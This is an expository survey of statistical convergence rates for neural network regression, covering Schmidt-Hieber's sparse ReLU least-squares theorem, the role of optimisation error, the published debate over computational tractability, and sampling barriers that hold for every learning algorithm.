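# Statistical rates and training guarantees for neural networks: why no efficient algorithm is known to reach the optimal rates

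## Rates, estimators and training: the background

Nonparametric regression is the statistical problem of recovering an unknown function from noisy examples without assuming a formula for it in advance. The data are n independent pairs (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ). Each input X is a list of d numbers, for instance the readings of d sensors on an engine, and each response Y is a single number, such as the fuel burned. In the simplest model

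Y = f₀(X) + noise,

where the noise averages to zero. The function f₀ is the regression function: f₀(x) is the average response at the input x. Of all functions of X it predicts Y with the smallest expected squared error, which is why Braun, Kohler and colleagues, in *Convergence rates for shallow neural networks learned by gradient descent*, take it as the thing to recover. An estimator is any rule that turns the n pairs into a function f̂. Its risk is the expected squared distance between f̂ and the regression function on a fresh input:

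R(f̂) = E[(f̂(X) − f₀(X))²].

The noise in the fresh response does not enter. Someone who knew f₀ exactly would have risk zero and would still mispredict individual responses.

A feed-forward neural network is one way to supply candidate functions. It alternates multiplication by a matrix with a simple nonlinear step. With two hidden layers the formula is

f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁ σ(W₀x + v₁) + v₂).

Training adjusts the weights, which are the entries of the matrices W and the shift vectors v. The activation function σ acts on each coordinate separately. Common choices are the ReLU, max(z, 0), and the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each coordinate of a hidden layer is a neuron. The number of neurons in a layer is its width, and the number of hidden layers is the network's depth. A shallow network has one hidden layer. Modern networks are often overparameterised, meaning that they have more weights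 than training examples. *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2017) gives the example of AlexNet, an image classifier with 60 million weights and 1.2 million training examples.

### The minimax rate

Without some assumption on the regression function f₀, the risk of any estimator may shrink arbitrarily slowly, as Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026) recall in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*. The usual assumption is smoothness. A function has smoothness b = q + s, where q is a whole number and 0 < s ≤ 1, if its partial derivatives of order q exist and differ between any two points x and z by at most a constant times ‖x − z‖^s. Smoothness 1 limits how steep the function can be, and smoothness 2 limits how quickly its slopes can change.

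Now fix a class of functions and a sample size. Every estimator has a worst case, the function in the class on which its risk is largest, and some estimator makes this worst case as small as it can be. The speed at which that smallest worst case shrinks as n grows is the minimax rate of the class. Proving such a rate takes an upper bound, from an estimator that reaches it, and a lower bound that holds for every estimator whatsoever. "Every" includes estimators that no computer could run. For functions of smoothness b in d variables, Charles Stone proved in 1982 that the rate is

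n^(−2b/(2b+d)).

Because the dimension d is in the denominator, the amount of data needed to reduce the risk grows rapidly with d. When b = 2, halving the risk takes about 2.4 times as much data with one input variable, about 11 times as much with ten, and 2^26 (about 67 million) times as much with a hundred. This is the curse of dimensionality. Stone's lower bound covers all methods, so no network can avoid the curse on this class, however it is trained.

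Faster rates therefore need a smaller class of functions. Schmidt-Hieber chose compositional functions, which are built by chaining simpler functions that each depend on few variables, and this choice has shaped most of the later work. Over this class, the exact minimiser of the training error in a suitable set of sparse networks reaches the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors. The exponent in this rate depends on the number of variables in the simpler functions instead of on d.

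### Three sources of error

The exact minimiser in that theorem is the empirical risk minimiser. For a chosen class of networks it is the member with the smallest training error,

(1/n) · Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))².

Most statistical theory studies this object. What a computer returns after training is some other network from the class. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, built a framework that takes this difference into account. Let f_best be the network in the class with the smallest risk, f_erm the empirical risk minimiser and f_trained the network that training actually delivers. Then

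R(f_trained) = R(f_best) + [R(f_erm) − R(f_best)] + [R(f_trained) − R(f_erm)].

The first term is the approximation error, the distance between f₀ and the closest function in the class. The middle bracket is the estimation error, which arises because the minimiser fits a finite noisy sample instead of the whole distribution. The last bracket is the effect of imperfect optimisation on the risk. It can be negative, because a network that fits the training data slightly less closely sometimes predicts better.

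Approximation theory bounds the approximation error by explicitly constructing networks that approximate the target function well. *A Survey on Statistical Theory of Deep Learning* (Suh and Cheng, 2024) reports that a deep ReLU network needs on the order of ε^(−d/b) weights to come within ε of every function of smoothness b, and that this order is sharp. Statistical learning theory bounds the estimation error by the capacity of the class, which for ReLU networks is roughly the number of weights. Together, these two bounds explain Stone's exponent. With N weights, the squared approximation error is about N^(−2b/d) and the estimation error is about N/n, leaving out logarithms. A larger network lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error, and the two balance at N = n^(d/(2b+d)), where both equal n^(−2b/(2b+d)). For b = 2, d = 10 and a million examples, this gives about 19,000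 nonzero weights.

Optimisation theory usually bounds the optimisation error, which is how far the training error of the network found lies above the smallest training error in its class. Schmidt-Hieber writes Δₙ for the average of this gap over samples. It is zero for an empirical risk minimiser and positive otherwise. Reducing it to zero is hard because the training error is a nonconvex function of the weights with many local minima, some higher than others, so a method that only decreases the training error can end at a poor one. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) describes the problem as intractable to solve to global optimality.

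The best available bounds on the three errors can be added only if they all hold for the same network. Many theorems in which gradient descent minimises the training error require an overparameterised network, for which the weight-counting bound N/n exceeds one and is useless. Other measures of capacity may still work, but this must be proved for the network that training returns. Braun and colleagues criticised the statistical papers for assuming away the optimisation error and the optimisation papers for lacking a statistical setting. Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026), in *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning*, also insist on treating the three errors together, and cite a proof that overparameterised networks can nearly minimise the training error and still miss the optimal rate.

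### Gradient training

Gradient descent starts from weights w₀, usually random, and repeatedly moves them a small distance in the direction in which the training error falls fastest:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · (gradient of the training error at wₜ).

The number η is the step size. Each step uses all n examples.

Stochastic gradient descent replaces the full gradient with the gradient of the squared error on one example, picked at random at each step. In the version that Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, every example is equally likely to be picked. Each step takes much less computation than a full gradient step but is noisier.

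Early stopping ends the training after a chosen number of steps, before the network fits the noise in the individual responses. Stopping too soon leaves a crude approximation of f₀, so the stopping time must balance approximation error against fitting noise, as the limit on network size does above.

Early stopping deliberately leaves a positive optimisation error. In a large network class, the exact minimiser of the empirical risk may fit every noisy response, and approaching it may be harmful. So to match that minimiser's rate, gradient training only needs to find some network whose risk shrinks equally fast.

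### Two meanings of "optimal"

Papers on trained networks call a method optimal for two different achievements, and much confusion comes from reading one as the other.

In the tradition of Stone, d stays fixed while n grows. A typical theorem has the form

R(f̂) ≤ C(d) · n^(−e) for all n ≥ n₀(d),

and the method has the optimal exponent if e matches the minimax rate. The theorem may leave both C(d) and n₀(d) unspecified. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in a published *Discussion of* Schmidt-Hieber's paper, showed how much can hide there. They took additive models, f₀(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), for which the exponent 2b/(2b+1) does not involve d at all. Schmidt-Hieber's proof, as it stood, needed n to be much larger than d^d. For ten variables that is ten billion examples, and for twenty it is about 10^26. Schmidt-Hieber (2020) replied in the *Rejoinder* that the results concern rates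 and that the proofs made no attempt to keep constants small. A variation of the argument gives additive models a bound of d · n^(−2b/(2b+1)) · log³n, provided that the optimisation error is small enough and d grows no faster than a power of n. That answers the objection for additive models. For compositional functions in general, the size of the constants needs its own argument.

The other meaning fixes the target error, say at 0.1, and lets d grow. The sample complexity is the number of examples a method needs to reach that error, as a function of d. It may grow like d, d² or e^d. A method is optimal in this sense if no other method needs fewer examples, up to constant or logarithmic factors.

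An optimal exponent does not guarantee an optimal sample complexity, because C(d) may be exponential in d. The converse implication also fails: if a method reaches error 0.1 from d² examples, its risk as n grows with d fixed might fall like 1/n, fall like n^(−1/10), or level off at 0.05.

Letting the dimension d grow with the sample size n can change whether a method is optimal, not just the constants in its risk. In *On the Saturation Effects of Spectral Algorithms in Large Dimensions*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) proved this by comparing two methods that use a kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Kernel ridge regression minimises the training error plus a penalty on complicated functions. Kernel gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and it uses early stopping instead of a penalty. A number s measures how smooth f₀ is relative to the kernel. For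 fixed d, both methods have the optimal exponent whenever s is at most 2. When n grows as a power of d and the inputs are uniform on a sphere, early-stopped gradient flow stays optimal up to logarithms, but kernel ridge regression is suboptimal for some powers whenever s exceeds 1. With s = 2 and n of order d², their formulas give a risk of order d^(−3/2) for ridge regression and d^(−2) for gradient flow. At d = 100 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, these are 0.001 and 0.0001.

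### Efficient methods and the open question

Neither meaning of "optimal" involves running time. An algorithm is efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in the sample size n and the input dimension d. For gradient training, the running time is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the time needed to compute one gradient, which grows with the number of weights and the number of examples used. An efficient algorithm therefore needs both the size of the network and the number of steps to be polynomial in n and d. Kohler and colleagues require only that the running time be polynomial in n, treating d as a constant. This weaker requirement allows a running time of n^d, but it rules out constructions that need a number of neurons or steps exponential in n.

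Efficient gradient training has a proved rate for some functions. Braun and colleagues analysed a shallow network with fewer weights than examples. They showed that its risk falls at the rate 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, with about n^1.75 gradient steps, or ten million when n is 10,000. The result holds for regression functions whose Fourier transform decays quickly, which in effect requires more smoothness as d increases.

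The central question is whether any polynomial-time method, and gradient training in particular, has a risk that shrinks at the rate proved for the exact minimiser. For plain smooth functions, local polynomial fitting reaches Stone's rate by solving small linear systems, so only gradient training is in doubt. For compositional functions, it is also in doubt whether any polynomial-time method reaches the rate. A negative answer would have precedents. Ghorbani and colleagues list statistical problems, such as detecting communities in random graphs, in which the limits on computation are far stricter than the limits on data. Training a network is also computationally hard in the worst case.

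Schmidt-Hieber accepted in the *Rejoinder* that the statistical theorem shifts the difficulty to the size of Δₙ, which may depend heavily on the step size, the starting weights and the shape of the training error. Six years later, writing about dependent data, Kohler and colleagues said that even for independent examples, nobody knows whether networks trained by gradient descent can attain the faster rate for compositional functions without the network or the number of steps growing exponentially with n.

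## Least squares over sparse deep networks

Schmidt-Hieber proved the compositional rate for least squares (empirical risk minimisation) over sparse, deep ReLU networks, with inputs in [0,1]^d and standard normal noise. The theorem also determines, up to constants and logarithmic factors, how the risk grows when an algorithm does not reach the minimum empirical risk. This tells us how close to the minimum an efficient algorithm would have to get to achieve the rate, though the theorem does not show how to find such an algorithm.

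### Compositional functions and their rate

The regression function has the form

f₀ = g_k ∘ … ∘ g₁ ∘ g₀,

where the output of each function becomes the input of the next. Each gᵢ takes a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers. Every number in its output depends on at most tᵢ of its inputs, with smoothness bᵢ, and a common constant K limits the size of the functions and their derivatives. An example is f₀(x₁, x₂, x₃) = g₁₁(g₀₁(x₁, x₃), g₀₂(x₁, x₂)), which has three inputs although no piece takes more than two. Additive models belong to the class, and so do sums of a fixed number of products of one-variable functions. An arbitrary smooth function of d variables also belongs to it, as a chain with a single piece and t₀ = d.

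Chaining can make a function rougher than its pieces. The square root has smoothness 1/2 on [0,1], but the square root of a square root is a fourth root, with smoothness 1/4. The effective smoothness of layer i takes this into account:

bᵢ* = bᵢ · min(bᵢ₊₁, 1) · … · min(b_k, 1).

The product contains only the layers applied after layer i, and a later layer changes the product only if its smoothness is below 1. Suppose an estimate of an inner piece is off by a small amount e. If the outer piece has smoothness 1 or more, the final value is off by at most a constant times e. If the outer piece has smoothness 1/2, the final value can be off by √e, so an error of 0.01 can become 0.1. Each smoothness in the product is capped at 1 because extra smoothness in the outer piece does not shrink an error from the inner piece.

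The slowest layer determines the rate of the whole function:

φₙ = maxᵢ n^(−2bᵢ*/(2bᵢ*+tᵢ)).

This is Stone's formula with bᵢ* and tᵢ in place of b and d. For a chain of two one-variable functions of smoothness 1/2, φₙ is n^(−1/3), whereas either function alone would give n^(−1/2). Usually f₀ has many decompositions, and the theorem applies to each, so we can use the one that gives the fastest rate.

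Schmidt-Hieber also proved a matching lower bound: over this class, no estimator has a worst-case risk below a constant times φₙ. The proof needs K to be large enough, the density of the inputs to stay between two positive constants, and no tᵢ to exceed the number of inputs of any earlier layer. It divides the domain of the slowest layer into cells of side w and, in each cell, either adds a small bump or leaves the function flat. After the later layers act on it, a bump has height of order w^(b*). About n·w^t examples fall into its cell, so its total squared effect on the data is about n·w^(2b*+t). With w = n^(−1/(2b*+t)), that effect is a constant, comparable to the noise, and no method can reliably tell which cells have bumps. Guessing wrongly in a fixed fraction of the cells gives a squared error of order w^(2b*), which is φₙ. Some well-established methods, including wavelet series, do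 much worse than this on compositional functions.

### The network class

The estimator must return a ReLU network with L hidden layers in which every weight lies between −1 and 1. At most N of the weights may differ from zero (these are the active weights), and the output may not exceed a bound F in absolute value. The theorem then has four conditions:

- F is at least K and at least 1.
- The depth L is at least a certain multiple of log n and at most of order nφₙ.
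- Every hidden layer has at least of order nφₙ neurons.
- The number N of active weights is of order nφₙ log n.

The width has no upper limit, so a network may have many more weights than there are examples, provided that nearly all of them are zero. Width and depth are easy to choose without knowing f₀, because a width of n always suffices and upper bounds on the tᵢ and bᵢ are enough to set the depth. The number of active weights is harder to choose because it has to match φₙ, which depends on the unknown smoothness of the pieces. Schmidt-Hieber thought it conceivable that a penalty proportional to N would yield the right number automatically, but did not prove it.

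The depth has to grow because ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions. Methods that rely on piecewise linear approximation usually cannot exploit smoothness beyond 2. A deep network gets round this by multiplying: with about m layers it can compute the product of two numbers to within roughly 2^(−m), and from products it can assemble polynomials. The errors become negligible once m is of order log n. The paper's original depth condition needed a repair, which Schmidt-Hieber and Vu (2023), in *Correction to "Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function"*, supplied:

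L ≥ log₂n · Σᵢ [(bᵢ + tᵢ)/(2bᵢ* + tᵢ)] · log₂(4·max(tᵢ, bᵢ)).

The 2020 version lacked the fraction in square brackets. The fraction exceeds one when later layers reduce a piece's effective smoothness to less than half its own smoothness, and that piece then needs more depth than the 2020 version stated. Otherwise, the new condition is weaker than the old one.

### Both directions of the theorem

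Recall that Δₙ is the average optimisation error of the returned network. Write rₙ = φₙ · L · log²n. There are constants C and C′, independent of n, such that

- if Δₙ ≤ C·rₙ, then R(f̂) ≤ C′·rₙ;
- if Δₙ ≥ C·rₙ, then Δₙ/C′ ≤ R(f̂) ≤ C′·Δₙ.

When L is of order log n, the smallest order allowed, rₙ is φₙ log³n. An exact minimiser has Δₙ = 0, so it reaches the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors. Any algorithm that gets within C·rₙ of the minimum has the same guarantee.

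The lower bound on the risk matters more for the computational question. Once the optimisation error Δₙ exceeds the threshold, the risk is equal to it up to a constant factor. If an algorithm returns networks from this class and its Δₙ falls like n^(−1/10), then its risk also falls like n^(−1/10), however favourable the regression function is. Neither chance nor an implicit bias towards good solutions can make up for a large optimisation error.

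When a class has far fewer active weights than there are examples, none of its networks can fit much of the noise, so a network with a needlessly large training error also has a large risk. In a class large enough to reproduce every noisy response, a larger training error need not mean a larger risk, which is why stopping the training early can often improve predictions. Schmidt-Hieber acknowledged in the *Rejoinder* that Δₙ no longer determines the statistical behaviour in such a class.

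### The oracle inequality

Both directions follow from one inequality, which compares f̂ with the network that an oracle who knew f₀ would pick from the class. Let A be the square of the largest gap between f₀ and that network. Then

Δₙ/4 − τₙ ≤ R(f̂) ≤ 4·(A + Δₙ) + τₙ,

where

τₙ = constant · F² · (N + 1) · log(n · (N + 1)^L · d) / n.

The upper bound starts from the definition of Δₙ. On average, the training error of f̂ exceeds that of the oracle's network f* by at most Δₙ. Substitute Y = f₀(X) + noise and multiply out the squares. The noise variance cancels, which leaves

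E[(1/n) Σ (f̂(Xᵢ) − f₀(Xᵢ))²] ≤ E[(f*(X) − f₀(X))²] + Δₙ + 2·E[(1/n) Σ noiseᵢ · f̂(Xᵢ)].

The last term measures how closely f̂ fits the noise. It would be zero for a function fixed before the data arrive, but it is usually positive because f̂ depends on the training data. Its size is limited because the class contains only a limited number of essentially different functions. Since the weights lie between −1 and 1, rounding each of them to a fine grid leaves a finite number H of networks and changes the output by at most 1/n. The noise term is then at most of order (log H)/n, plus a fraction of the left-hand side that can be subtracted from both sides. Inserting the bound on H gives τₙ, and the same count justifies replacing the average over the training inputs with the expectation over a fresh input.

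The lower bound comes from comparing f̂ with the exact minimiser instead of f*. Noise can account for only about τₙ of the difference between their training errors, so if the difference is much larger, f̂ must be far from f₀.

The last step is to bound A. Schmidt-Hieber divides the domain of each piece into about M small cubes and builds a network that approximates a Taylor polynomial on each. This takes of order M log n active weights and gives an error of order M^(−b/t). After the later layers are applied, the squared error is of order M^(−2b*/t), and setting M = nφₙ makes this of order φₙ for the slowest layer. The same choice gives N = nφₙ log n. The logarithm in τₙ is of order L log n, so τₙ is of order φₙ · L · log²n. The three logarithms in the final bound therefore come from the size of the network, the number of functions in the class, and the depth. Schmidt-Hieber thought the log²n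 factor was probably an artefact of the proof.

### A worked example

Take ten inputs and the target

f₀(x) = h(f₁(x₁) + … + f₁₀(x₁₀)),

where h and all the fᵢ have smoothness 2. The chain has three layers. The functions fᵢ each depend on one variable and have effective smoothness 2, which gives n^(−4/5), and h gives the same. The sum depends on ten variables, but it has derivatives of every order, so one may assign it any smoothness. With smoothness 20 its rate is n^(−40/50), again n^(−4/5). Hence φₙ = n^(−4/5).

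For a million examples this is about 0.000016. Stone's rate for an arbitrary function of ten variables with smoothness 2 is n^(−2/7), or 0.019, some 1,200 times as large. But the theorem bounds the risk by φₙ log³n, and log³n is about 2,600 at this sample size. The advantage disappears:

| Examples | Any smooth function, n^(−2/7) | This target, n^(−4/5) | This target with log³n |
|---|---|---|---|
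| 10^6 | 0.019 | 0.000016 | 0.042 |
| 10^8 | 0.0052 | 0.0000004 | 0.0025 |
| 10^10 | 0.0014 | 0.00000001 | 0.00012 |

With every other constant set to one, the compositional bound falls below Stone's rate at about 12 million examples. This comparison slightly disfavors the compositional bound, because it leaves out the log³n factor that the same theorem also puts into the bound for networks on arbitrary smooth functions. It is still the right comparison for a user who could fit local polynomials instead, since they reach Stone's rate without logarithms.

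Setting the other constants to one favors the theorem, however. At a million examples, the corrected depth condition requires at least 148 hidden layers (the original required 246), and with L = 148 the expression φₙ · L · log²n is 0.45. The upper limit on the depth is of order nφₙ, which is 16, so the two conditions are compatible only if the unstated constant in that limit is at least about ten. The explicit formula in the approximation step allows up to 3.9 million active weights for a single fᵢ with K = 1, which is more than the number of examples. The theorem describes how the risk scales as n grows, but it gives no useful guarantee for a million examples.

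### The search for the minimiser

With the constant again set to one, the formula nφₙ log n gives 219 active weights for a million examples. A fully connected network with ten inputs and twenty hidden layers of 100 neurons has nearly 200,000 weights. There are about 10^742 ways to choose 219 active weights from 200,000, and each choice leaves a nonconvex problem in 219 unknowns.

The number of possible placements, 10^742, adds little to the risk bound because it enters only through its logarithm divided by n, which is about 0.0017. But a method that tried the placements one by one would need a number of trials proportional to 10^742. This gap between a number and its logarithm is the main reason a least-squares theorem can establish a fast rate without showing how to achieve it.

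The count does not prove that the search is hard, since a better method need not try every placement. In the *Rejoinder*, Schmidt-Hieber pointed out that the proof constructs a specific pattern of connections that attains the rate. One could fix that pattern in advance and train only the active weights, though the network might then be less able to adapt to structure in the data. This would remove the search over placements, but optimizing the weights would still be a nonconvex problem.

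The theorem does not cover ordinary gradient training, because such training does not return a sparse network. Ghorbani and colleagues plotted the trained weights of the first fully connected layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, and found an almost Gaussian distribution with no sign of sparsity. VGG-19 has about 143 million weights, 123 million of them in fully connected layers, and its training set contained about 1.2 million images. One can still apply the oracle inequality with N = 143 million, but N/n is then about 120, before the logarithm and the constants, so the bound is uninformative.

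Schmidt-Hieber replied that engineers had meanwhile developed many methods for sparse networks. Some delete small weights after training and can remove about 90% of the weights in fully connected layers without loss of performance. Others start from a sparse pattern and rewire it during training. These methods make sparsity less artificial than it looked, but the theorem needs far fewer active weights than training examples. Removing 90% of VGG-19's fully connected weights would still leave 12 million, ten times the number of training images. Good pruning results in practice also do not imply a bound on Δₙ.

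We can also drop sparsity and count every weight of a smaller, fully connected network. In the worked example, such a network with width of order M and depth of order log n has about M² log n weights. Ignoring logarithms, its estimation error is M²/n and its squared approximation error is M^(−4). The two balance at M = n^(1/6), which gives a risk bound of n^(−2/3). The exponent still doesn't depend on the dimension, but at a million examples n^(−2/3) is 0.0001, about six times φₙ. In this argument, sparsity improves a fast rate to the optimal one.

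### Least squares without sparsity

Kohler and Langer showed that a different shape of network recovers the full rate. Their result, in Kohler and Langer, in *Discussion of "Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function"*, concerns fully connected ReLU networks with a constant number of neurons per layer and a depth that grows as a power of n. Every piece of the composition must have smoothness at least 1, and smoothness and number of variables may differ even between pieces of the same layer. The inputs must be bounded, and the responses may have tails about as heavy as a normal distribution. If a piece with smoothness b depends on t variables, it requires a depth of order n^(t/(2(2b+t))), and the slowest piece sets the depth of the network. The exact least-squares network, with its output cut off at a multiple of log n, then has risk at most of order

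(log n)⁴ · max n^(−2b/(2b+t)),

where the maximum runs over the pieces.

In the worked example, the depth is of order n^(1/10). The width is constant, so the number of weights is also of order n^(1/10), compared with about n^(1/5) log n in the sparse construction. Very deep networks can use fewer weights because the capacity of a ReLU network grows roughly with the number of weights times the depth, and here that product is of order n^(1/5). The logarithmic factor is larger than before, with (log n)⁴ about 36,000 at a million examples.

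Every connection in these networks is present from the start, so there is no need to search over placements. Kohler and Langer noted that this makes the estimate much easier to implement. It is still not easy to compute, because the estimator is defined as the exact minimiser of a nonconvex training error. Schmidt-Hieber also doubted that such extremely deep and narrow networks resemble those in use. Dmitry Yarotsky had shown that at such depths the best approximation requires weights that depend discontinuously on the target, so two nearly identical functions may need quite different weights. Schmidt-Hieber took this as a hint of possible instability in training, which moves the weights in small steps.

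Earlier least-squares results also assume exact minimisation. For networks with one hidden layer, Schmidt-Hieber reviews earlier results that include a rate of n^(−2b/(2b+d+5)), which is slower than Stone's, and a rate of order √(d · log n / n) for functions whose Fourier transform decays fast enough. The second rate goes back to Andrew Barron's work in the early 1990s. Braun and colleagues later proved a rate with the same power of n, 1/√n, for gradient descent on their own Fourier class.

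Results for deep networks used compositional assumptions before they covered the ReLU. Bauer and Kohler proved in *On Deep Learning as a Remedy for the Curse of Dimensionality* that least-squares networks avoid the curse of dimensionality on functions with a restricted structure. In the simplest case, the function depends on the input only through t linear combinations of its coordinates. More complicated functions are built by feeding several such functions into further functions of t variables and adding the results. If all the parts have smoothness b, the rate is n^(−2b/(2b+t)), up to logarithmic factors. Michael Kohler and Adam Krzyżak had proved this for b up to 1, and Bauer and Kohler extended it to smoother functions. Their theorem requires an activation function at least as smooth as the regression function, which excludes the ReLU.

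The choice of activation function matters less for the rate than this history suggests. Kohler and Langer proved that a small network of smooth sigmoidal neurons can approximate a ReLU to within any ε, so results for one type carry over to the other. The approximation uses weights that grow like 1/ε², but Kohler and Langer knew of no statistical reason to prefer small weights, as long as the weights grow no faster than a power of n. Schmidt-Hieber required weights of at most one because gradient descent usually starts from small weights and ends near them, so it may not reach a minimiser with huge weights.

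### The exchange on computation

The *Annals of Statistics* published the theorem in 2020 with several discussions, and the discussants in two of them questioned whether one can analyse the statistics separately from the algorithm. Ghorbani and colleagues placed the theorem in a classical tradition that separates statistical from computational questions by assuming a near-minimiser and deriving its rate. In practice, people train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which the discussants considered an important constraint on any theory meant to explain the success of deep learning. They supported this with an experiment in which such training failed on a smooth function of a single direction, for which the theorem predicts a nearly parametric rate.

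Shamir, writing as a computer scientist, listed computational tractability among the many open questions about deep learning. According to the *Rejoinder*, Shamir also based an argument on implicit regularisation, the tendency of gradient methods to pick out particular solutions among the many that fit the data. If the algorithm determines which of these solutions it returns, a statistical guarantee has to refer to that algorithm.

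Schmidt-Hieber answered that the theorem covers every method that returns a sparse network, not just one fixed estimator. The method enters through Δₙ, where the expectation may also be taken over the algorithm's random choices. The difficulty is therefore in bounding Δₙ, which he hoped to study in later work. He also conjectured that, with noisy responses, implicit regularisation would not be enough even for consistency once a network fits the data exactly.

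Each side is right about a different kind of training. If an algorithm stays inside the sparse class, the theorem separates the two questions, because the algorithm's implicit bias can affect the rate only by changing Δₙ. The theorem does not separate them for the large dense networks that Ghorbani and colleagues and Shamir had in mind, because two such networks can both have zero training error and still have very different risks.

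The *Rejoinder* also defended idealisation in general, pointing out that statisticians accept theory for the lasso even though it assumes penalty levels that standard software does not use. The lasso is a linear regression method with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients. The comparison only partly holds, because the lasso minimises a convex function, and a computer can find the exact minimiser in reasonable time at whatever penalty level the theory requires. No efficient algorithm is known for finding the minimiser for deep networks.

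In the worked example the noise has variance one, so the training error of a good network is close to one. To reach φₙ without the logarithms at a million examples, the algorithm must bring Δₙ, the excess of its training error over the global minimum, down to about 0.000016. Even the weaker target with log³n allows an excess of only about 0.04. The user cannot check the stricter target from the training error, because the average of a million squared noise values fluctuates by about 0.0014 from sample to sample.

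Schmidt-Hieber sketched one way to bound Δₙ. Anna Choromanska and colleagues had drawn an analogy between the training error of a network and the energy of a spin glass, a disordered magnet. The analogy suggests that the local minima lie in a band just above the global minimum, and that the band's thickness depends on the network's width. If someone made this rigorous, the thickness would bound Δₙ for every method that ends in a local minimum, without an analysis of the individual algorithm. For the optimal rate, the band would also have to shrink about as fast as φₙ, which the heuristic argument does not establish.

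The experimental evidence in the *Rejoinder* is mixed. Schmidt-Hieber cited simulations with Konstantin Eckle in which deep networks came fairly close to the theoretical bounds on regression problems. Training could also find, to some extent, the multiplication network that the proof relies on, but only from carefully chosen starting weights. A run that got stuck in a local minimum with a large training error might have to be restarted.

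## Barriers that hold for every algorithm

A training run that ends far above the smallest training error is weak evidence of a general barrier, because other starting weights or another network might have done better. Impossibility theorems cover all methods of a given kind. For neural networks, they concern three questions: how much can be learned about a function from n of its values, how long it takes to find the network with the smallest training error, and how long it takes to find a good predictor of any form.

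### The sampling barrier

Approximation theorems give error rates in terms of the number of weights in a network. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, asked whether a method that sees only function values can reach the same rates in terms of the number of values it uses.

They define a class of functions by how well networks approximate each one. For a fixed α > 0, a function f on [0,1]^d belongs to the class if its values lie between −1 and 1 and if, for every N, some ReLU network with at most N nonzero weights is within N^(−α) of f at every point. The networks have at most ℓ layers of weights (ℓ − 1 hidden layers), and no weight exceeds N^θ in absolute value. With α = 2, halving the error bound takes only about 1.4 times as many weights.

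A method picks n points, receives the exact values of f at those points, and may return any function. It may use randomness and unlimited computing time.

For polynomials, n function values determine about n coefficients, so the error falls at the same rate in the number of samples as in the number of coefficients. The survey *Approximation of Functions* (2026) reports that practical sampling methods often come close to the theoretical benchmarks on many classical function classes. *Nonlocal techniques for the analysis of deep ReLU neural network approximations* (2025) describes such a method for Sobolev functions, a standard class of smooth functions. The method uses least squares over a suitable linear space, and the number of random sample points exceeds the dimension of the space by only a logarithmic factor.

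Network classes behave differently. Write γ = θℓ + ⌊ℓ/2⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down, and suppose that ℓ is at least 3. Grohs and Voigtlaender proved that the best possible worst-case error, measured at the worst point of the cube, falls like n^(−β) with

β = (1/d) · α/(α + γ).

This exponent never exceeds 1/d, however large α is, and it is zero if the depth may grow without limit as N grows. For ten inputs, three hidden layers, weights of at most one and α = 2, we get γ = 2 and β = 1/20, so halving the error takes 2^20 (about a million) times as many samples.

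The proof places a bump between the sample points. The steepest slope that a network of limited depth with N bounded weights can have is of order N^γ, so it can compute a bump of width 1/M and height about N^γ/M. For N = M^(1/(α+γ)), this height equals N^(−α), and the bump belongs to the class, up to a constant, because networks with at least N weights reproduce it and the zero function is close enough for smaller ones. The proof then divides the cube into at least 2n cells and considers one possible bump in each. The n sample points miss at least half of the cells. If f is a bump in a missed cell or the negative of that bump, the method receives only zeros and returns the same answer for both, so its error for one of them is at least the height of the bump. With cells of width about n^(−1/d), this height is of order n^(−β).

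The limit on the slope implies that the values of f at two points a distance h apart differ by at most a constant times h^(α/(α+γ)). Sampling f on a regular grid and copying the value at the nearest grid point therefore reaches this rate, with an error of order n^(−β). No training method has a better exponent than this simple method in the worst case over this class.

In mean square the barrier is much weaker, because a missed bump fills only about 1/n of the cube. Grohs and Voigtlaender's bound allows the root-mean-square error to fall at most like n^(−1/2−α/(α+γ)). Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, sharpened this with a short argument. They place a single bump at a random position and give it a random sign. Cubes of side n^(−1/d)/2 around the sample points cover at most half of the domain, so with probability at least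 one half every sample misses the bump. For weights of at most one, the exponent of the root-mean-square error is then at most

1/2 + (1/d) · α/(α + ⌊ℓ/2⌋).

The risk is the square of the error. In the example with ten inputs, the 2021 bound allowed the risk to fall as fast as n^(−2), but the 2025 bound allows it to fall no faster than n^(−1.1). It is not known whether the newer bound is sharp.

The compositional rate of the previous section is compatible with this barrier, because it is always slower than 1/n and the mean-square barrier only rules out rates somewhat faster than 1/n. As for smooth functions, balancing approximation against estimation under noisy responses gives this class a risk of n^(−2α/(2α+1)), up to logarithmic factors. This approaches 1/n as α grows, so noise limits the rate before the shortage of samples does. The theorem does show that a rate in the number of weights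 cannot be read as a rate in the number of samples, and it rules out dimension-free guarantees that hold at every point of the cube.

The uniform barrier also holds for narrower classes. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, studied targets that are themselves ReLU networks of a prescribed architecture and quantified how many samples any training algorithm needs for a given uniform accuracy. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) gives a more favourable result for the smooth activation tanh, where almost any 2P + 1 sample points suffice to construct a network whose uniform error is within a constant factor of the best. Here P measures the size of the network. This guarantee is relative to the best network of one size, and the paper notes that a small error may still require many samples.

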